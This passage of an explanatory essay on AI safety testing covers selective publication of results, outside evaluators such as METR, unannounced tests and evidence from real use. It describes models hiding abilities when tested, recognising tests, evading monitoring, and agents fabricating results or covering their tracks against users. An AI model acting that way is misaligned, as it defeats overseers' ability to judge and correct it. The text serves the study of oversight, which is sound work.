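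A developer can also mislead by publishing selectively, even if every published result is accurate. Suppose it runs seven versions of the test in the release example, with independent errors, and publishes one pass if it gets any. A harmless model will almost certainly pass at least one version, but so will 52% of dangerous models. After a published pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is 5.5%. A reader who thinks the developer ran only one test will think the chance is 1.2% and wrongly conclude that the model does not need safeguards. Announcing all planned tests in advance would prevent this if the developer also had to publish every result.

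### Outside evaluators, unannounced tests and evidence from real use

Outside evaluators help limit a developer's influence on tests of its models, because they can decide how much effort to put into the tests and which results to report. Their involvement does not by itself stop a model from hiding its abilities, and they usually depend on the developer for access.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, and it advises the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000.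 It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its findings.

Unannounced tests reduce the influence of both the developer and the model on the results. A model that cannot distinguish a test from real use cannot behave well only when it is tested. In the release example, reducing the share of dangerous models that hide from 50% to 20% would raise the value of the test from 0 to 1.4. A tester can preserve the incentive to meet the standard by announcing that tests will take place and keeping only their timing and content secret.

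This remedy depends on how well the test is disguised, and newer models are better at recognising tests. Tests built from real conversations may still contain clues. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had models replace up to the last nine messages in real exchanges, but how test-like the exchanges seemed still depended partly on which model had produced the originals. A model that treats every exchange as a possible test might behave well everywhere. That would make it safer in use while it lasted, but the tester would still not know what the model could do.

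Evidence from real use avoids the gap between test and deployment because it concerns the behaviour the developer ultimately cares about. It can also help restore the assumption that the developer knows its test's error rates. The Decoder reports 44 documented incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which the agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. This count shows that such behaviour happens but not how often, since nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. METR wants independent investigators to establish what caused such incidents, including whether particular training methods contributed.

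Models may also learn to evade the monitoring that produces this evidence. METR says that a conventional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because investigators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

Evidence from real use works best for frequent, minor misbehaviour, which a developer can observe many times and correct, but it comes late for severe harm. In the release example, a developer that trusts its test expects one in 82 cleared models to be dangerous. If half of the dangerous models behave safely whenever they are tested, the true figure is about one in 16. The developer might have to release dozens of models to notice the difference, and would lose 100 each time one of them was dangerous.
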